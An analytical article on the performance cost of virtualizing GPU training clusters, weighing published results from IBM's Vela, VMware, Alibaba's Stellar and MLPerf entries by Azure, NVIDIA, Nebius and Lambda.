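In the ATS fault, a single missing value disabled the direct path. The value sets the smallest unit of memory for which a card with ATS may request a translation. The physical card stores it once, and all its virtual functions rely on it. Linux wrote the value only when it turned on ATS for the physical card, and it skipped that step when the host's IOMMU was in its more permissive mode. Turning on ATS for the virtual functions then failed. The network driver in the guest found no ATS at startup and did not set up GPUDirect.

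An average can hide the effect of lost interrupts. Eleven channels per card was the fastest network setting and might have come out best in a bandwidth test, but it also caused the most delays. In training, a three-second delay in a 25-second step makes the step 12 percent longer for every GPU in the job. Because the bug was in KVM, these delays count as virtualization overhead, but only until the operator installs the fix.

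The loss from rate limiting is harder to attribute to virtualization. On Vela, the host's management traffic and the guest's training traffic share a network card through separate virtual functions. When engineers limited the speed of the host's function, the guest's all-reduce throughput became erratic over 1,000 consecutive runs and dropped by up to 90 percent, even though the guest's function had no limit. The cause was a bug in a new congestion-control feature from a recent firmware upgrade, and the card's manufacturer later fixed it. Virtualization did not create the bug, but it created the conditions for it because the host and the guest both needed the card. A separate card for management traffic would have avoided the problem.

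The fault that stopped GPUDirect on newer Intel processors is similar. The processor and the devices set rules at startup for dividing the data from a read request, but the hardware did not follow them when the IOMMU was on. The flaw was in the processor and its firmware, but virtual machines need the IOMMU for isolation, while the owner of a bare-metal server can often leave it off and avoid the flaw.

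The two link problems have no obvious connection to the hypervisor. When a server starts, the devices at both ends of a PCIe link negotiate its speed. Mohan and colleagues measured about 25 percent less all-reduce throughput on newer servers from one manufacturer than on older ones. Turning off the negotiation and fixing the links at their maximum speed raised throughput by 5 to 25 percent.

Links also sometimes slowed during operation, to as little as 4 GB/s, which Gershon and colleagues call the most frequent failure they list. Resetting the device, often by restarting the virtual machine, fixed the problem at least 95 percent of the time, but the cause was still unknown when they wrote. One slow link in one of four servers could be mistaken for a large virtualization loss, so a comparison of bare metal with virtual machines should start by checking link speeds on both sides.

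IBM's published instructions also conflict on whether to use PCIe "relaxed ordering", which can raise throughput by letting some of a device's transfers overtake others instead of keeping them in strict order. Seelam and colleagues (2023) and Gershon and colleagues (2024) list disabling it among their tuning steps, but Mohan and colleagues (2025) list enabling it. The 2024 list repeats the 2023 one almost word for word, so IBM may have changed the setting later, or one of the versions may contain a mistake. IBM doesn't report measurements of the setting's effect, so anyone repeating the work would have to try both.

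### Two tests that found larger losses

The largest loss in a GPU test comes from *MaLV-OS*, a proposal for an operating system specialised for machine learning. Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three models from the MLPerf Training benchmark on a server with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, first on bare metal and then in a KVM virtual machine with GPU passthrough. They limited the bare-metal server to the virtual machine's 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. Training took 13 percent longer on average in the virtual machine. The slowdown was largest for a model that marks kidney tumours in medical scans, which took 37 percent longer to train on eight GPUs.

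Bitchebe and Balmau attribute the loss to the preprocessing that the CPU does before data reaches the GPUs. The tumour model needs a lot of preprocessing, and its slowdown grew with the number of GPUs. Suppose preprocessing takes 30 seconds on bare metal and 40 in a virtual machine, and runs at the same time as the GPU work. If one GPU needs 100 seconds for its work, the job takes 100 seconds either way. Eight GPUs need only about 13 seconds, so they wait for data, and the job takes a third longer in the virtual machine.

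This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The virtual machine read its training data through a shared folder, and slow reads from that folder would produce the same pattern. Slow traffic between the GPUs would too, since it also matters more as the number of GPUs grows. Bitchebe and Balmau do not mention pinning virtual processors or using large memory pages, two of the usual remedies. They used only one server, so the test included no network traffic between GPUs.

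The result matters most for jobs that use the main processor heavily. Mohan and colleagues say that computation in language-model training is limited mainly by the GPUs, and their single-server tests on A100s, which included transfers between main memory and GPU memory, stayed within about 5 percent of bare metal. Bitchebe and Balmau expected the loss to be higher on A100 and H100 GPUs than on their V100s, but IBM's A100 results do not show a higher loss for the models it tested. VMware reports 95 to 100 percent of bare-metal performance on servers with eight H100s, although it measured inference (running trained models), not training.

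The other large loss is in main memory throughput. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (Takahashi, Hayami and colleagues, 2025) examines a research cloud at the University of Osaka. A virtual machine that occupied a whole server reached 383 GB/s, compared with 490 GB/s on bare metal, a loss of 22 percent. Several scientific programs that depend on memory speed also ran slower, two of them at a third of their bare-metal speed.

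The bare-metal memory figure comes from an earlier test of a different machine, a supercomputer in Kyoto with the same processors and memory. The virtual machine in Osaka was 3 percent faster than the Kyoto machine in a test of pure arithmetic, so a difference of a few percent between the two means little, but 22 percent is too large to dismiss. Takahashi and colleagues attribute it partly to the operators not having tied the virtual processors to physical cores.

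This loss would hardly affect an all-reduce with GPUDirect, since its data never passes through main memory. Loading training data and saving copies of the model could become slower, but the Osaka study tested no GPUs, so it does not show how much slower.

Its network measurements do show throughput when traffic passes through the hypervisor's host. The operators avoided passthrough and SR-IOV so that they could move virtual machines to other clouds. On a 200 Gb/s network, a single TCP stream between virtual machines on two servers reached 12.9 Gb/s. With 16 streams, and several queues between guest and host instead of one, the total rose to 80.4 Gb/s. Several pairs of virtual machines together reached 126 Gb/s. IBM's virtual machines, which had direct access to the network card, came within 2 percent of the limit in the same kind of test.

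### Controlled tests over InfiniBand

IBM's comparison used Ethernet, but many large training clusters use InfiniBand. The best controlled test on InfiniBand is VMware's *InfiniBand/RoCE Setup and Performance on vSphere 7.x* (2022). VMware set up 16 servers to boot either on bare metal or with its hypervisor, which rules out differences in hardware. Each virtual machine had direct access to a whole 100 Gb/s network card, with SR-IOV turned off, and a separate card carried management traffic. The tests ran on CPUs, without GPUs.

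VMware first measured how many messages per second the servers could exchange, and found performance near bare metal at every message size. VMware's chart is even less precise than IBM's heat map, because its InfiniBand axis is logarithmic and runs from one to ten billion messages per second. A 10 percent loss would take up less than half a percent of the chart's height.

The application tests are more useful because VMware gives the numbers. It ran five scientific simulations, which exchange data between servers as they run. The virtual machine got 44 of each server's 48 processor cores. VMware also ran the simulations on bare metal with only 44 cores, so the performance lost by giving up four cores can be separated from other losses. The table shows the results on 16 servers over InfiniBand, with the last column calculated from VMware's figures.

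| Simulation | Bare metal with 44 cores, loss against 48 | Virtual machine with 44 cores, loss against 48 | Virtual machine against bare metal with 44 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM (fluid flow) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| WRF (weather) | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| LAMMPS (materials) | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| GROMACS (biomolecules) | 7% | 8% | 1% |
| NAMD (biomolecules) | 4% | 7% | 3% |

With equal numbers of cores, the virtual machines lost between 0 and 3 percent. In four of the five simulations, most of the total loss came from the four missing cores. Language-model training would probably lose less from the missing cores, because the GPUs do most of its computing.

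These results suggest that a hypervisor need not slow InfiniBand traffic much between 16 servers. But the tests used no GPUs, and therefore no GPUDirect, so they did not cover ATS or NCCL's choice of route, the parts of the path that caused IBM the most trouble. VMware's 2018 paper *Scaling HPC and ML with GPUDirect RDMA on vSphere 6.7* compared GPUDirect over InfiniBand with and without a hypervisor. Small messages took about 5 microseconds in both cases. But that test used only two servers with one GPU each, on a 56 Gb/s network, a small fraction of the network speed of current GPU servers.

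IBM may have newer results. *To Virtualize or Not to Virtualize*, by Mohan, Chen and colleagues, was presented at the SC25 supercomputing conference in 2025 and covers two case studies. According to the abstract, one is about virtual machines that match bare-metal RoCE, and the other is about virtual machines with "bare-metal InfiniBand-like performance". The abstract gives no figures, and the second phrase doesn't necessarily refer to a test on InfiniBand.

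The "InfiniBand-like" claim may instead describe IBM's second-generation system, Vela2, whose virtual machines have H100 GPUs. Seelam's slides, *Insights Gained from Delivering Two Generations of AI Supercomputers and Storage Solutions*, list a 3.2 Tb/s RoCE network for its GPUs, four times the per-server capacity of the testbed where IBM compared virtual machines with bare metal. The claim could then mean that Ethernet performs as well as InfiniBand. The slides give no bare-metal comparison for Vela2. None of these tests compared GPU all-reduce over InfiniBand with and without a hypervisor.

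## What does sharing the network card among guests cost?

IBM and VMware ran one virtual machine per server when they compared virtualization with bare metal. A public cloud may have to fit a hundred guests on one server, all sharing a few network cards. Lu and colleagues, who built the Stellar network for Alibaba's cloud, argue that SR-IOV has serious limits under those conditions. They measured a 9 percent loss of bandwidth for large messages on a standard card with virtual functions. Most of the problems they describe grow with the number of guests or customers, so a lab that runs one guest per server and has the cluster to itself would avoid nearly all of them.

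### Too many guests for the hardware

An ordinary container packages a program with its libraries but runs on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose every container on the server. Alibaba's customers have no reason to trust each other, so it runs their programs in secure containers, which are lightweight virtual machines. Lu and colleagues consider them as well isolated as traditional virtual machines. Each secure container used to get at least one virtual function on a network card. In the cluster that runs trained models for customers, some servers hold over 100 secure containers.

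The number of virtual functions is hard to change. On the cards Alibaba bought, an operator with two virtual functions in use can't add a third without first removing both. Alibaba therefore had to choose the number when the host started. Each virtual function sets aside 2.4 GB of memory for 63 queues of 5,000 messages, so creating a reserve of a hundred would take 240 GB.

The PCIe switches set a tighter limit on how many virtual functions can use GPUDirect RDMA. Each virtual function has its own device identifier, which must be in the switch's lookup table before the function can use GPUDirect RDMA. On one of Alibaba's server models, each switch's table holds only 32 identifiers. The server has four switches and four network cards, and Lu and colleagues put the maximum at eight virtual functions per card, or 32 per server. Those numbers make sense if every switch has to list the functions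 of all four cards. Any further containers can't use the direct path to the GPUs.

Guests with a lot of memory also start slowly. The hypervisor can't predict which parts of its memory a guest will use for RDMA, so it pins all of it in advance. Stellar pins memory only when a program first uses it for a transfer. Lu and colleagues measured these start-up times:

| Guest memory | Everything pinned at start | Pinned on demand |
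|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 160 GB | 37 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.6 TB | 305 seconds | 20 seconds |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this gain. It describes the improvement as 15-fold in some places and 30-fold in another, and its chart supports the lower figure. The text also says that pinning 1.6 TB takes 390 seconds, which is longer than the whole start-up time in the chart.

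### How much speed a shared card loses

Lu and colleagues tested transfers between two servers, each with eight GPUs and four network cards. With virtual functions and VxLAN on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 card, latency for 8-byte messages was 7 percent higher, and bandwidth for 8 MB messages was 9 percent lower. The paper reports no other message sizes for this setup.

The 9 percent loss combines the effects of the virtual function and the encapsulation. VxLAN adds about 50 bytes to each packet, roughly 1 percent of a 4 KB packet or 5 percent of a 1 KB packet, so the extra bytes probably don't explain the whole loss. The rest could come from the card looking up its forwarding rules, or from the virtual function itself. A virtual machine with direct access to its card doesn't have to lose 9 percent. In NVIDIA's OpenStack test, virtual machines reached 194 Gb/s on a 200 Gb/s InfiniBand link, which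 needs no VxLAN. That is 3 percent below the link's nominal speed, and bare metal would probably have lost some of that too.

Alibaba's production figures also suggest a smaller typical loss. Lu and colleagues report that Stellar raised average RDMA throughput by only 1.37 percent. This is a rough guide, because average throughput depends on how much data customers send as well as on the card's capacity.

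The translation cache can cause a larger loss. Lu and colleagues tested a worst case by setting the page size to 4 KB and having a 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6 card send data between GPUs over 16 connections in turn, each with its own buffers. Throughput fell from 190 Gb/s to 170 Gb/s for messages over 2 MB, and to about 150 Gb/s for messages over 32 MB. PCIe operations slowed at the same time, as expected if the card had to keep requesting translations from the IOMMU.

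Sixteen 32 MB buffers cover about 131,000 pages of 4 KB, several times what the cache can hold. With 2 MB pages, they cover only 256, so a training server that uses large pages should see little of this loss. Sharing the card increases the loss, because each additional virtual device leaves less of the cache for the others.

The largest losses occur when one card handles thousands of connections. Liu, Qian and colleagues monitored an Alibaba network with about half a million active containers for a year and recorded 14,251 performance problems (*Mitigating Scalability Walls of RDMA-based Container Networks*, 2025). Each container had its own virtual function, and the cards handled the VxLAN rules in hardware.

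When a ConnectX-6 had rules for more than 7,200 connections, its total bandwidth immediately fell by 13 to 37 percent. The bandwidth was still low six minutes later, even after the number of connections had dropped to 600. The newer BlueField-3 could stop responding with 10,000 encapsulation rules, which cut off every container on the server. Of three containers training the same model, one ran steadily at about 15 Gb/s, while another repeatedly dropped below 1 Gb/s.

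These were Docker containers, and Liu and colleagues trace the problems to the network cards and their drivers, not to a hypervisor. The same workload would still have these problems on bare metal if the cards handled as many connections and rules. The card makers confirmed all eight likely causes the team reported and had released fixes for four of them when the paper appeared.

Sharing a card also lets one customer slow down another. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), a paper on attacks that exhaust a card's resources, describes how virtual functions have separate queues and translation state but all depend on the same physical card. Alibaba saw a slowdown without an attack when rules for some containers' TCP traffic delayed other containers' RDMA traffic.

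### Stellar's alternative to virtual functions

Alibaba built its own 400 Gb/s network card for Stellar. Guests get virtual devices that the host's software creates, and the host takes part in setting up a connection but not in the transfers:

1. A program in the guest asks to open a connection or register a buffer, and the guest's driver passes the request to the host.
2. The host checks the request and sets up the card. It also pins the memory if no earlier request has done so.
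3. The host makes one of the card's doorbell registers visible inside the guest.
4. The program writes to the doorbell, and the card transfers the data directly.

All the virtual devices share the physical card's identifier, so they don't fill up the lookup table in the PCIe switch. Lu and colleagues report that Stellar supports up to 64,000 virtual devices and can create one in 1.5 seconds. Ordinary TCP traffic takes a separate route that is about 5 percent slower than using virtual functions. Alibaba accepts this because training jobs use TCP mainly for control messages.

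Stellar's split between setup and transfer comes from two earlier designs, HyV and MasQ. *MasQ* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported almost the same performance as bare-metal RDMA, but neither design was optimized for GPU memory. When Lu and colleagues tested the approach with transfers between GPUs, the data went through the root complex and throughput peaked at 141 Gb/s. Stellar reached 393 Gb/s because its card already has the final address of the GPU memory and can mark its requests as translated. A claim of "bare-metal performance" for RDMA may therefore not hold for GPUDirect RDMA, which training needs.

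With Stellar's own card, the hypervisor made almost no difference to latency or throughput for messages from 2 bytes to 8 MB. IBM's heat map couldn't show whether virtual machines slow down the smallest messages, and this test suggests they don't have to. The test covers only transfers between two servers, not an all-reduce.

Pinning memory on demand introduced a new fault. Stellar pins memory in blocks of 2 MB, but a doorbell takes up only 4 KB. In one case, the GPU's driver placed a queue of commands right next to a doorbell, so the block that the host registered for the GPU covered both. The network program then ended, and the guest reused the doorbell's old address for another GPU queue, but the IOMMU still mapped that address to the network card. When the GPU tried to read its commands, it accessed the card's doorbell instead, causing unrecoverable errors. Alibaba fixed this by moving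 the doorbells to a separate range of addresses.

The shared identifier also prevents the IOMMU from distinguishing between guests, because an IOMMU normally uses the device identifier to determine which memory a request may reach. Stellar relies on the card to keep guests apart instead. It gives each guest its own registers and its own "protection domain", and the card rejects any transfer in which the queue and the memory belong to different domains.

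*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) lists shared protection domains and insufficient IOMMU enforcement among the weaknesses that can let a transfer reach memory outside its assigned area. Stellar doesn't share domains between guests, but if its card or driver made a mistake, the IOMMU would probably not stop one guest from reaching another's memory. With virtual functions, the IOMMU has a separate identifier for each guest, so it can check each guest's transfers individually. Stellar therefore gains some of its flexibility by relying more on the card, which matters if the virtual machine is meant to provide security.

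### Training with and without the hypervisor

Lu and colleagues also trained five language models on 256 GPUs, eight times as many as in IBM's comparison. Four were GPT models with 7 to 175 billion weights, and the fifth was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text. They ran each model in both secure and ordinary containers, with the same Stellar cards. To load the network, they took half the GPUs from each of two network segments and assigned the work to them at random. Training took nearly the same time with and without the hypervisor.

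The paper doesn't give the differences as percentages. Its chart shows times of up to about 20 seconds, so a 2 percent difference in a 10-second run would be about 1 percent of the chart's height. The result rules out a large slowdown, but a loss of 1 percent would look the same as none.

The test result also applies only to Stellar's card. Lu and colleagues did not report training in secure containers with virtual functions on a ConnectX-7, so it is unclear how much the 9 percent bandwidth loss would have slowed training. For a lab that buys standard cards, the test is evidence that the hypervisor itself need not slow training much, but it does not measure the lab's own setup.

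The paper's headline claim that Stellar speeds up training by up to 14 percent comes from a different experiment, which did not test virtualization. On the older cards, all packets of a connection take the same route through the network, so several busy connections can end up on one link while other links are idle. Stellar spreads each connection's packets over 128 routes. To test this, Lu and colleagues compared Stellar with the ConnectX-7 on 1,024 GPUs, using ordinary containers for both.

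Stellar was 0.72 percent faster on average when the scheduler placed communicating GPUs close together. With random placement, it was 6 percent faster on average and 14 percent faster at most. The paper's introduction wrongly gives 14 percent as the average. A bare-metal cluster could gain just as much from the same routing, so these percentages don't measure the slowdown from virtual functions.

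All of these results come from Alibaba employees evaluating Alibaba's product. They configured the competing cards themselves, and they had an interest in showing that virtual functions perform badly and that Stellar's virtualization adds no overhead. No outside group has repeated the tests on Alibaba's card. ByteDance has made a similar claim about Jakiro, its own virtual network card. According to the abstract published by ACM SIGCOMM (2025), the networking conference where both companies presented, Jakiro's RDMA performance is "close to that of the physical RDMA", but the abstract includes no figures.

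### One guest per server, one tenant per cluster

A lab that trains large models would normally give each server to a single guest. On a machine like Azure's, with eight GPUs and eight InfiniBand cards, the guest needs eight virtual functions for its training traffic, well below the 32 that caused trouble for Alibaba. That number stays the same while the server is used for training, so the reset required to change it doesn't matter. At Alibaba's rate, eight virtual functions would reserve about 19 GB, around 1 percent of the memory in a server with 1.6 TB.

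The start-up delay is also negligible for long training runs. If every server spends 390 seconds pinning memory at the start of a 30-day run, the lab loses 0.015 percent of its time. Lu and colleagues report that a training job on 10,000 GPUs has a link failure about every three days. Even if the lab restarted all its virtual machines after each failure, pinning would take only 0.15 percent of the time, and the lab could usually restart just the training program instead. The delay would bother researchers more if they run many short experiments and want a fresh virtual machine for each one.

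The lab has only one tenant, so it doesn't need VxLAN and avoids both the overhead of encapsulation and the thousands of rules that overloaded Alibaba's cards. If the lab wants to separate its own teams on the same network, it could use partition keys on InfiniBand, or assign whole servers to each team and separate their traffic at the switches.

It can also skip other cloud features that slow down transfers, such as live migration, which moves a running program to another server during maintenance. MigrRDMA, a prototype described in another ACM SIGCOMM abstract, supports live migration for containers that use RDMA, but adds 3 to 9 percent overhead in the data path. A training job can instead save its state and restart elsewhere.

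The translation cache still matters with one guest, so the lab would need large memory pages and working ATS. It would also have any overhead from the virtual function, which Alibaba's figures don't separate from the overhead of VxLAN. It could avoid virtual functions by giving the guest the whole network card, as VMware did in its InfiniBand tests. The host would then need another card for its own traffic, and an attacker who took over the guest would have more control over the physical card.

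## How much slower do whole training jobs run at thousands of GPUs?

In the largest published comparison, a training job on 10,752 GPUs took 2 percent longer in Azure's virtual machines than on NVIDIA's bare-metal cluster. These were two separate clusters, so the hypervisor is only one possible cause of the gap. IBM and Alibaba kept the hardware the same in their tests, but those tests stopped at 32 and 256 GPUs. Given how much benchmark results vary between well-tuned clusters, the Azure result is consistent with a virtualization loss anywhere from zero to about 8 percent, but hard to reconcile with a loss of 20 percent.

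### Azure's GPT-3 run

The result comes from MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark measures how fast a system trains a model to a fixed quality (MLCommons, *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*). Companies run it on their own machines and submit the times for review.

In version 3.1, from November 2023, the largest model was GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. The job covers only a small part of real training. It starts from a partly trained copy of the model and ends when the model reaches a "log perplexity" of 2.69 on a set of web text. At that level, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among about 15 equally likely ones.

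Microsoft ran the job on 1,344 of its ND H100 v5 virtual machines, each with eight H100 GPUs. NVIDIA used the same number of H100s, and both clusters had NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand network. NVIDIA gives the times from MLCommons' results as 3.92 minutes for its own entry (3.1-2007) and 4.01 minutes for Azure's (3.1-2002). The gap is 5.4 seconds, or 2.3 percent. Both times are accurate only to a hundredth of a minute, so the real gap could be from 4.8 to 6 seconds.

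NVIDIA estimates that its cluster would need 8 days to train GPT-3 on 3.7 trillion tokens, the amount it considers best for a model of that size. A 2.3 percent slowdown would add over four hours to that job.

### Is a gap of five seconds more than noise?

Training has random elements, such as the order in which the model sees its data, so two runs of the same program on the same machines can take different times to reach the target quality, even if the hardware works at exactly the same speed. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), companies therefore have to run each benchmark several times, and the required number of runs depends on the benchmark. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest.

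The variation between runs depends heavily on the task. *AIBench Training* (2020) reports how many passes through the training data repeated runs needed to reach their target. The standard deviation was 1.1 percent of the mean for image classification, 9.4 percent for translation and 23.5 percent for writing image captions. Each figure comes from only five to eight runs, and the models are much older and smaller than GPT-3.

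The table shows how often two equally fast clusters would differ by at least 2.3 percent through chance alone. It assumes that each company makes three runs and that the times follow a bell curve.

| Variation between single runs | Chance of a gap of 2.3 percent or more |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Almost none |
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 23% |
| 5% | 63% |

GPT-3 probably belongs in the upper half of the table, because its job starts from a partly trained model and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* notes that runs vary much more early in training. But if runs vary by 2 percent, chance would still produce such a gap in about one of every four or five comparisons.

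The calculation also ignores that the benchmark program tests the model's quality only at intervals, so a run can finish only at one of these tests. If the tests were 10 seconds apart, one extra test would add more time than the 5.4-second gap between Azure and NVIDIA. Azure's machines could then have been slightly faster than NVIDIA's but have needed one more test. If both needed the same number of tests, the gap would reflect a real difference in speed. The times of individual runs and of each training step would help distinguish these cases, but Microsoft and NVIDIA give only the final scores in their articles.

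The five-second gap may well be real, but the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish it from noise with any confidence.

### What else differed between the clusters

Even if the gap is real, the hypervisor may not be the cause. Salvator's *Acing the Test* identifies NVIDIA's cluster as Eos, the company's own supercomputer. NVIDIA describes Eos and the Azure cluster as "entirely different" systems. Their network layouts, power limits and processor settings may all have differed.

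One possible difference is SHARP, the feature that lets network switches add up gradients. NVIDIA says it used SHARP for four smaller benchmarks in the same round, but doesn't mention it for GPT-3. If only Eos used SHARP for GPT-3, some of the gap would come from the switches.

However, MLCommons (2023) lists Azure's run as a joint submission with NVIDIA, and Salvator writes that Azure used the same NVIDIA software platform as Eos. This makes a large difference in tuning less likely. But the comparison isn't independent, since NVIDIA helped produce both results and sells the GPUs in both clusters.

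Other benchmark results show roughly how much similar systems can differ. In an MLPerf inference test, Microsoft's H100 virtual machines ran at 99 to 105 percent of the speed of bare-metal servers with the same GPUs. A hypervisor doesn't make a GPU faster, so the advantage of up to 5 percent must have come from something else, such as software or settings. In the June 2026 training round, ten of AMD's partners submitted results on its hardware. Their language-model results were within 6 percent of AMD's own, according to AMD's statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

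Differences of this size could hide a virtualization loss or look like one. If Azure's cluster would have been 2 percent slower than Eos even without a hypervisor, the loss from virtualization was almost zero, but if it would have been 5 percent faster, the loss was about 8 percent. A 20 percent loss would require Azure's cluster to be about 15 percent faster than Eos for other reasons, which is hard to believe with the same GPUs, the same type of network and shared software.

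### What a four-minute run leaves out

A benchmark this short can miss rare faults. The 1,344 virtual machines ran for about 90 hours combined. A hypervisor bug that occurs on each machine once every 1,000 hours on average would have only about a 9 percent chance of appearing during the benchmark, but it would occur almost 1,000 times in a 30-day job on the same cluster.

The time lost then depends on what the bug does. If it stalls the job for three seconds each time, as IBM's lost interrupts sometimes did, the month's work takes about 50 minutes longer, a loss of 0.1 percent. If it crashes the job and each restart adds ten minutes, the loss is over 20 percent. Frequent stalls would have noticeably increased Azure's time, and rare ones add little. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about slowdowns than about reliability.

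MLPerf programs may also hide delays that ordinary training code would show. A GPU normally receives its instructions from the server's main processor, so a delay on the processor can leave the GPU idle. Virtualization can cause such delays, for instance by delivering interrupts late. NVIDIA's engineers avoid much of this idle time with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations so that the processor can start them all at once.

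For the June 2026 round, NVIDIA put entire training steps of its mixture-of-experts models into such graphs, so that processor delays no longer held up training. It did this partly because small variations in processor speed can cause cascading delays on clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs. The graphs, together with changes that merged many small GPU operations, made training more than 8 percent faster for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and 93 percent faster for the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. A lab whose researchers run less optimized code could lose more speed to virtualization than MLPerf results suggest, especially with small models.

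### Azure's 2026 record

MLCommons published version 6.0 of the benchmark on June 16, 2026. In that round, Azure set the record for Llama 3.1 405B, which replaced GPT-3 as the suite's large language model, by training it in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Microsoft (2026) called this "the fastest time to train yet at the largest reported scale" for this benchmark. The 2023 run on GPT-3 used more GPUs, though of an older type.

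The 2026 result would be valuable evidence if the machines were virtual, but we can't tell from Microsoft's account whether they were. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's technical blog, describes 2,048 "compute tray nodes" in 128 racks and mentions neither virtual machines nor bare metal. Azure's entry in MLCommons' collection of company statements is blank. Microsoft's 2023 article, by contrast, had a section on "the power of virtualization".

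Azure rents GB200 servers as virtual machines. In a guide, Microsoft engineer Gitau tells readers to deploy one to repeat Azure's inference results, which were within 1 percent of the best for Llama 3.1 405B. But the training record comes from Fairwater, Microsoft's infrastructure for training the largest models, and Fairwater may be set up differently from the servers customers rent.

Each GPU had a 100 GB/s network connection through NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 cards and Spectrum-X Ethernet switches, using a protocol called MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection). *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes MRC as an extension of RoCE. The network card spreads each connection's packets over many paths, typically 128 to 256, and stops using a path when packets go missing. OpenAI and Microsoft use MRC in their largest training clusters. Azure's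 2026 record therefore ran on Ethernet, whereas its 2023 record ran on InfiniBand.

Even if the machines were virtual, a suitable comparison would be hard to find. NVIDIA also used 8,192 GB200 GPUs in version 6.0, but it trained a different model, DeepSeek-V3, according to its *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. The table shows Azure's result next to two others for Llama 3.1 405B. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

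| Entry | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, version 6.0 | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 965 |
| CoreWeave, version 6.0 | 4,096 GB300 | 9.77 | 667 |
| NVIDIA, version 5.1 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.79 | 802 |

Azure used 45 percent more GPU-hours than CoreWeave, a cloud company. But the GB300 is a newer chip that NVIDIA says trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, and a job usually takes more GPU-hours on a larger cluster. The NVIDIA entry is from the previous round and used older software. These differences would hide a virtualization loss of a few percent.

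Azure's post does report step time, which would suit a proper test because it doesn't depend on how many steps the model needs. Each training step took 1.27 seconds, varying by only 0.04 to 0.05 percent. The whole run had time for about 330 steps, so a run that happened to need seven more would take 2 percent longer even if the machines were no slower. If two clusters differed only in having a hypervisor, comparing their step times could reveal a slowdown of half a percent, which would probably be invisible in their MLPerf scores.

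The post also reports that traffic between racks added only about 20 milliseconds to each step, or 1.6 percent, because the GPUs did most of this communication while they were computing. The most urgent exchanges stayed on NVLink, which connects up to 72 GPUs in one of these racks. The job's total time is therefore a poor measure of network performance.

### Nebius's claim of "bare-metal-class" speed

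Nebius does say that its machines are virtual. It claims "bare-metal-class performance on virtual instances" in its *MLPerf® Training 6.0*, but gives no bare-metal results of its own. Lambda, a rival, submitted results from a bare-metal cluster with the same number and type of GPUs, and published them in its *MLPerf Training v6.0*. The table compares the two companies' times, in minutes, on 72 GB300 GPUs.

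| Model | Nebius (virtual) | Lambda (bare metal) | Fastest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.87 | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.20 | 18.35 | 18.05 |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 37.65 | Not listed | 36.54 |

Nebius was 2.4 percent slower than Lambda on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8 percent faster on the second model. Three other entries for Llama 3.1 8B fell between the two: NVIDIA's at 11.75 minutes, HPE's at 11.82 and GigaComputing's at 11.84. GigaComputing, a server manufacturer, was 2.2 percent slower than Lambda and only 0.3 percent faster than Nebius, so a gap of about 2 percent seems ordinary among systems with the same GPUs.

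These results support Nebius's claim for computation, but they barely test the network. All 72 GPUs are in one rack and exchange data over NVLink, so the data doesn't have to pass through the network cards. Nebius's best-known results, the fastest times for both language models among single servers with eight B300 GPUs, barely test the network either. Nebius could have achieved all these times even if its hypervisor badly slowed traffic between servers.

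Nebius's runs on eight B300 servers are more relevant, since 64 GPUs in separate servers have to use the network. Nebius trained Llama 3.1 8B in 14.42 minutes and GPT-OSS-20B in 23.48, but doesn't compare these times with anyone else's. CoreWeave submitted the same models on 64 GPUs connected by InfiniBand, but used the older B200, so the absolute times aren't comparable. Lambda's single-server B200 times make it possible to compare how much faster each type of GPU trains on eight servers than on one.

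| Model and GPU | One server, minutes | Eight servers, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, B300 (Nebius) | 72.01 | 14.42 | 4.99 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, B200 (Lambda, CoreWeave) | 85.26 | 16.54 | 5.15 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, B300 (Nebius) | 83.62 | 23.48 | 3.56 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, B200 (Lambda, CoreWeave) | 96.46 | 26.98 | 3.58 times |

Nebius's virtual machines gained 3 percent less than the B200 servers on one model and under 1 percent less on the other. If virtualization had cut network speed drastically, the difference should have been larger, unless both jobs hid nearly all their communication. This check is rough because it combines B200 results from two companies, CoreWeave didn't specify in its statement whether its servers were bare metal, and a faster GPU has less computing time in which to hide communication.

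The network may not be the reason the speed-ups fall well short of eight. With more GPUs, companies often process more text per step, and the model may then need more text in total to reach the same quality. MLCommons lets companies choose the batch size and two other training settings for Llama 3.1 8B, as long as the model's progress matches that of reference runs. Without that restriction, such settings can have a large effect. In MLPerf's more permissive "open" division, HPE cut the time for Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack from 475 minutes to 50 by shortening the warm-up phase and using smaller batches.

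Software matters more than virtualization in these results, too. Lambda's training time for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 18.7 percent from the previous round to this one on the same type of system, and Lambda attributes the drop entirely to better software. A comparison between virtual machines and bare metal would not isolate the effect of virtualization if one side used software from a few months earlier.

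### Why Vela's 80 percent is not a loss of 20 percent

IBM has published results for virtual machines at a larger scale. On Vela, Mohan and colleagues trained Granite-50B, a language model with 50 billion weights, on up to 1,536 GPUs. The job scaled almost perfectly up to about 256 GPUs and reached around 80 percent of the ideal throughput at about 1,500. The 20 percent shortfall doesn't measure the loss from virtualization.

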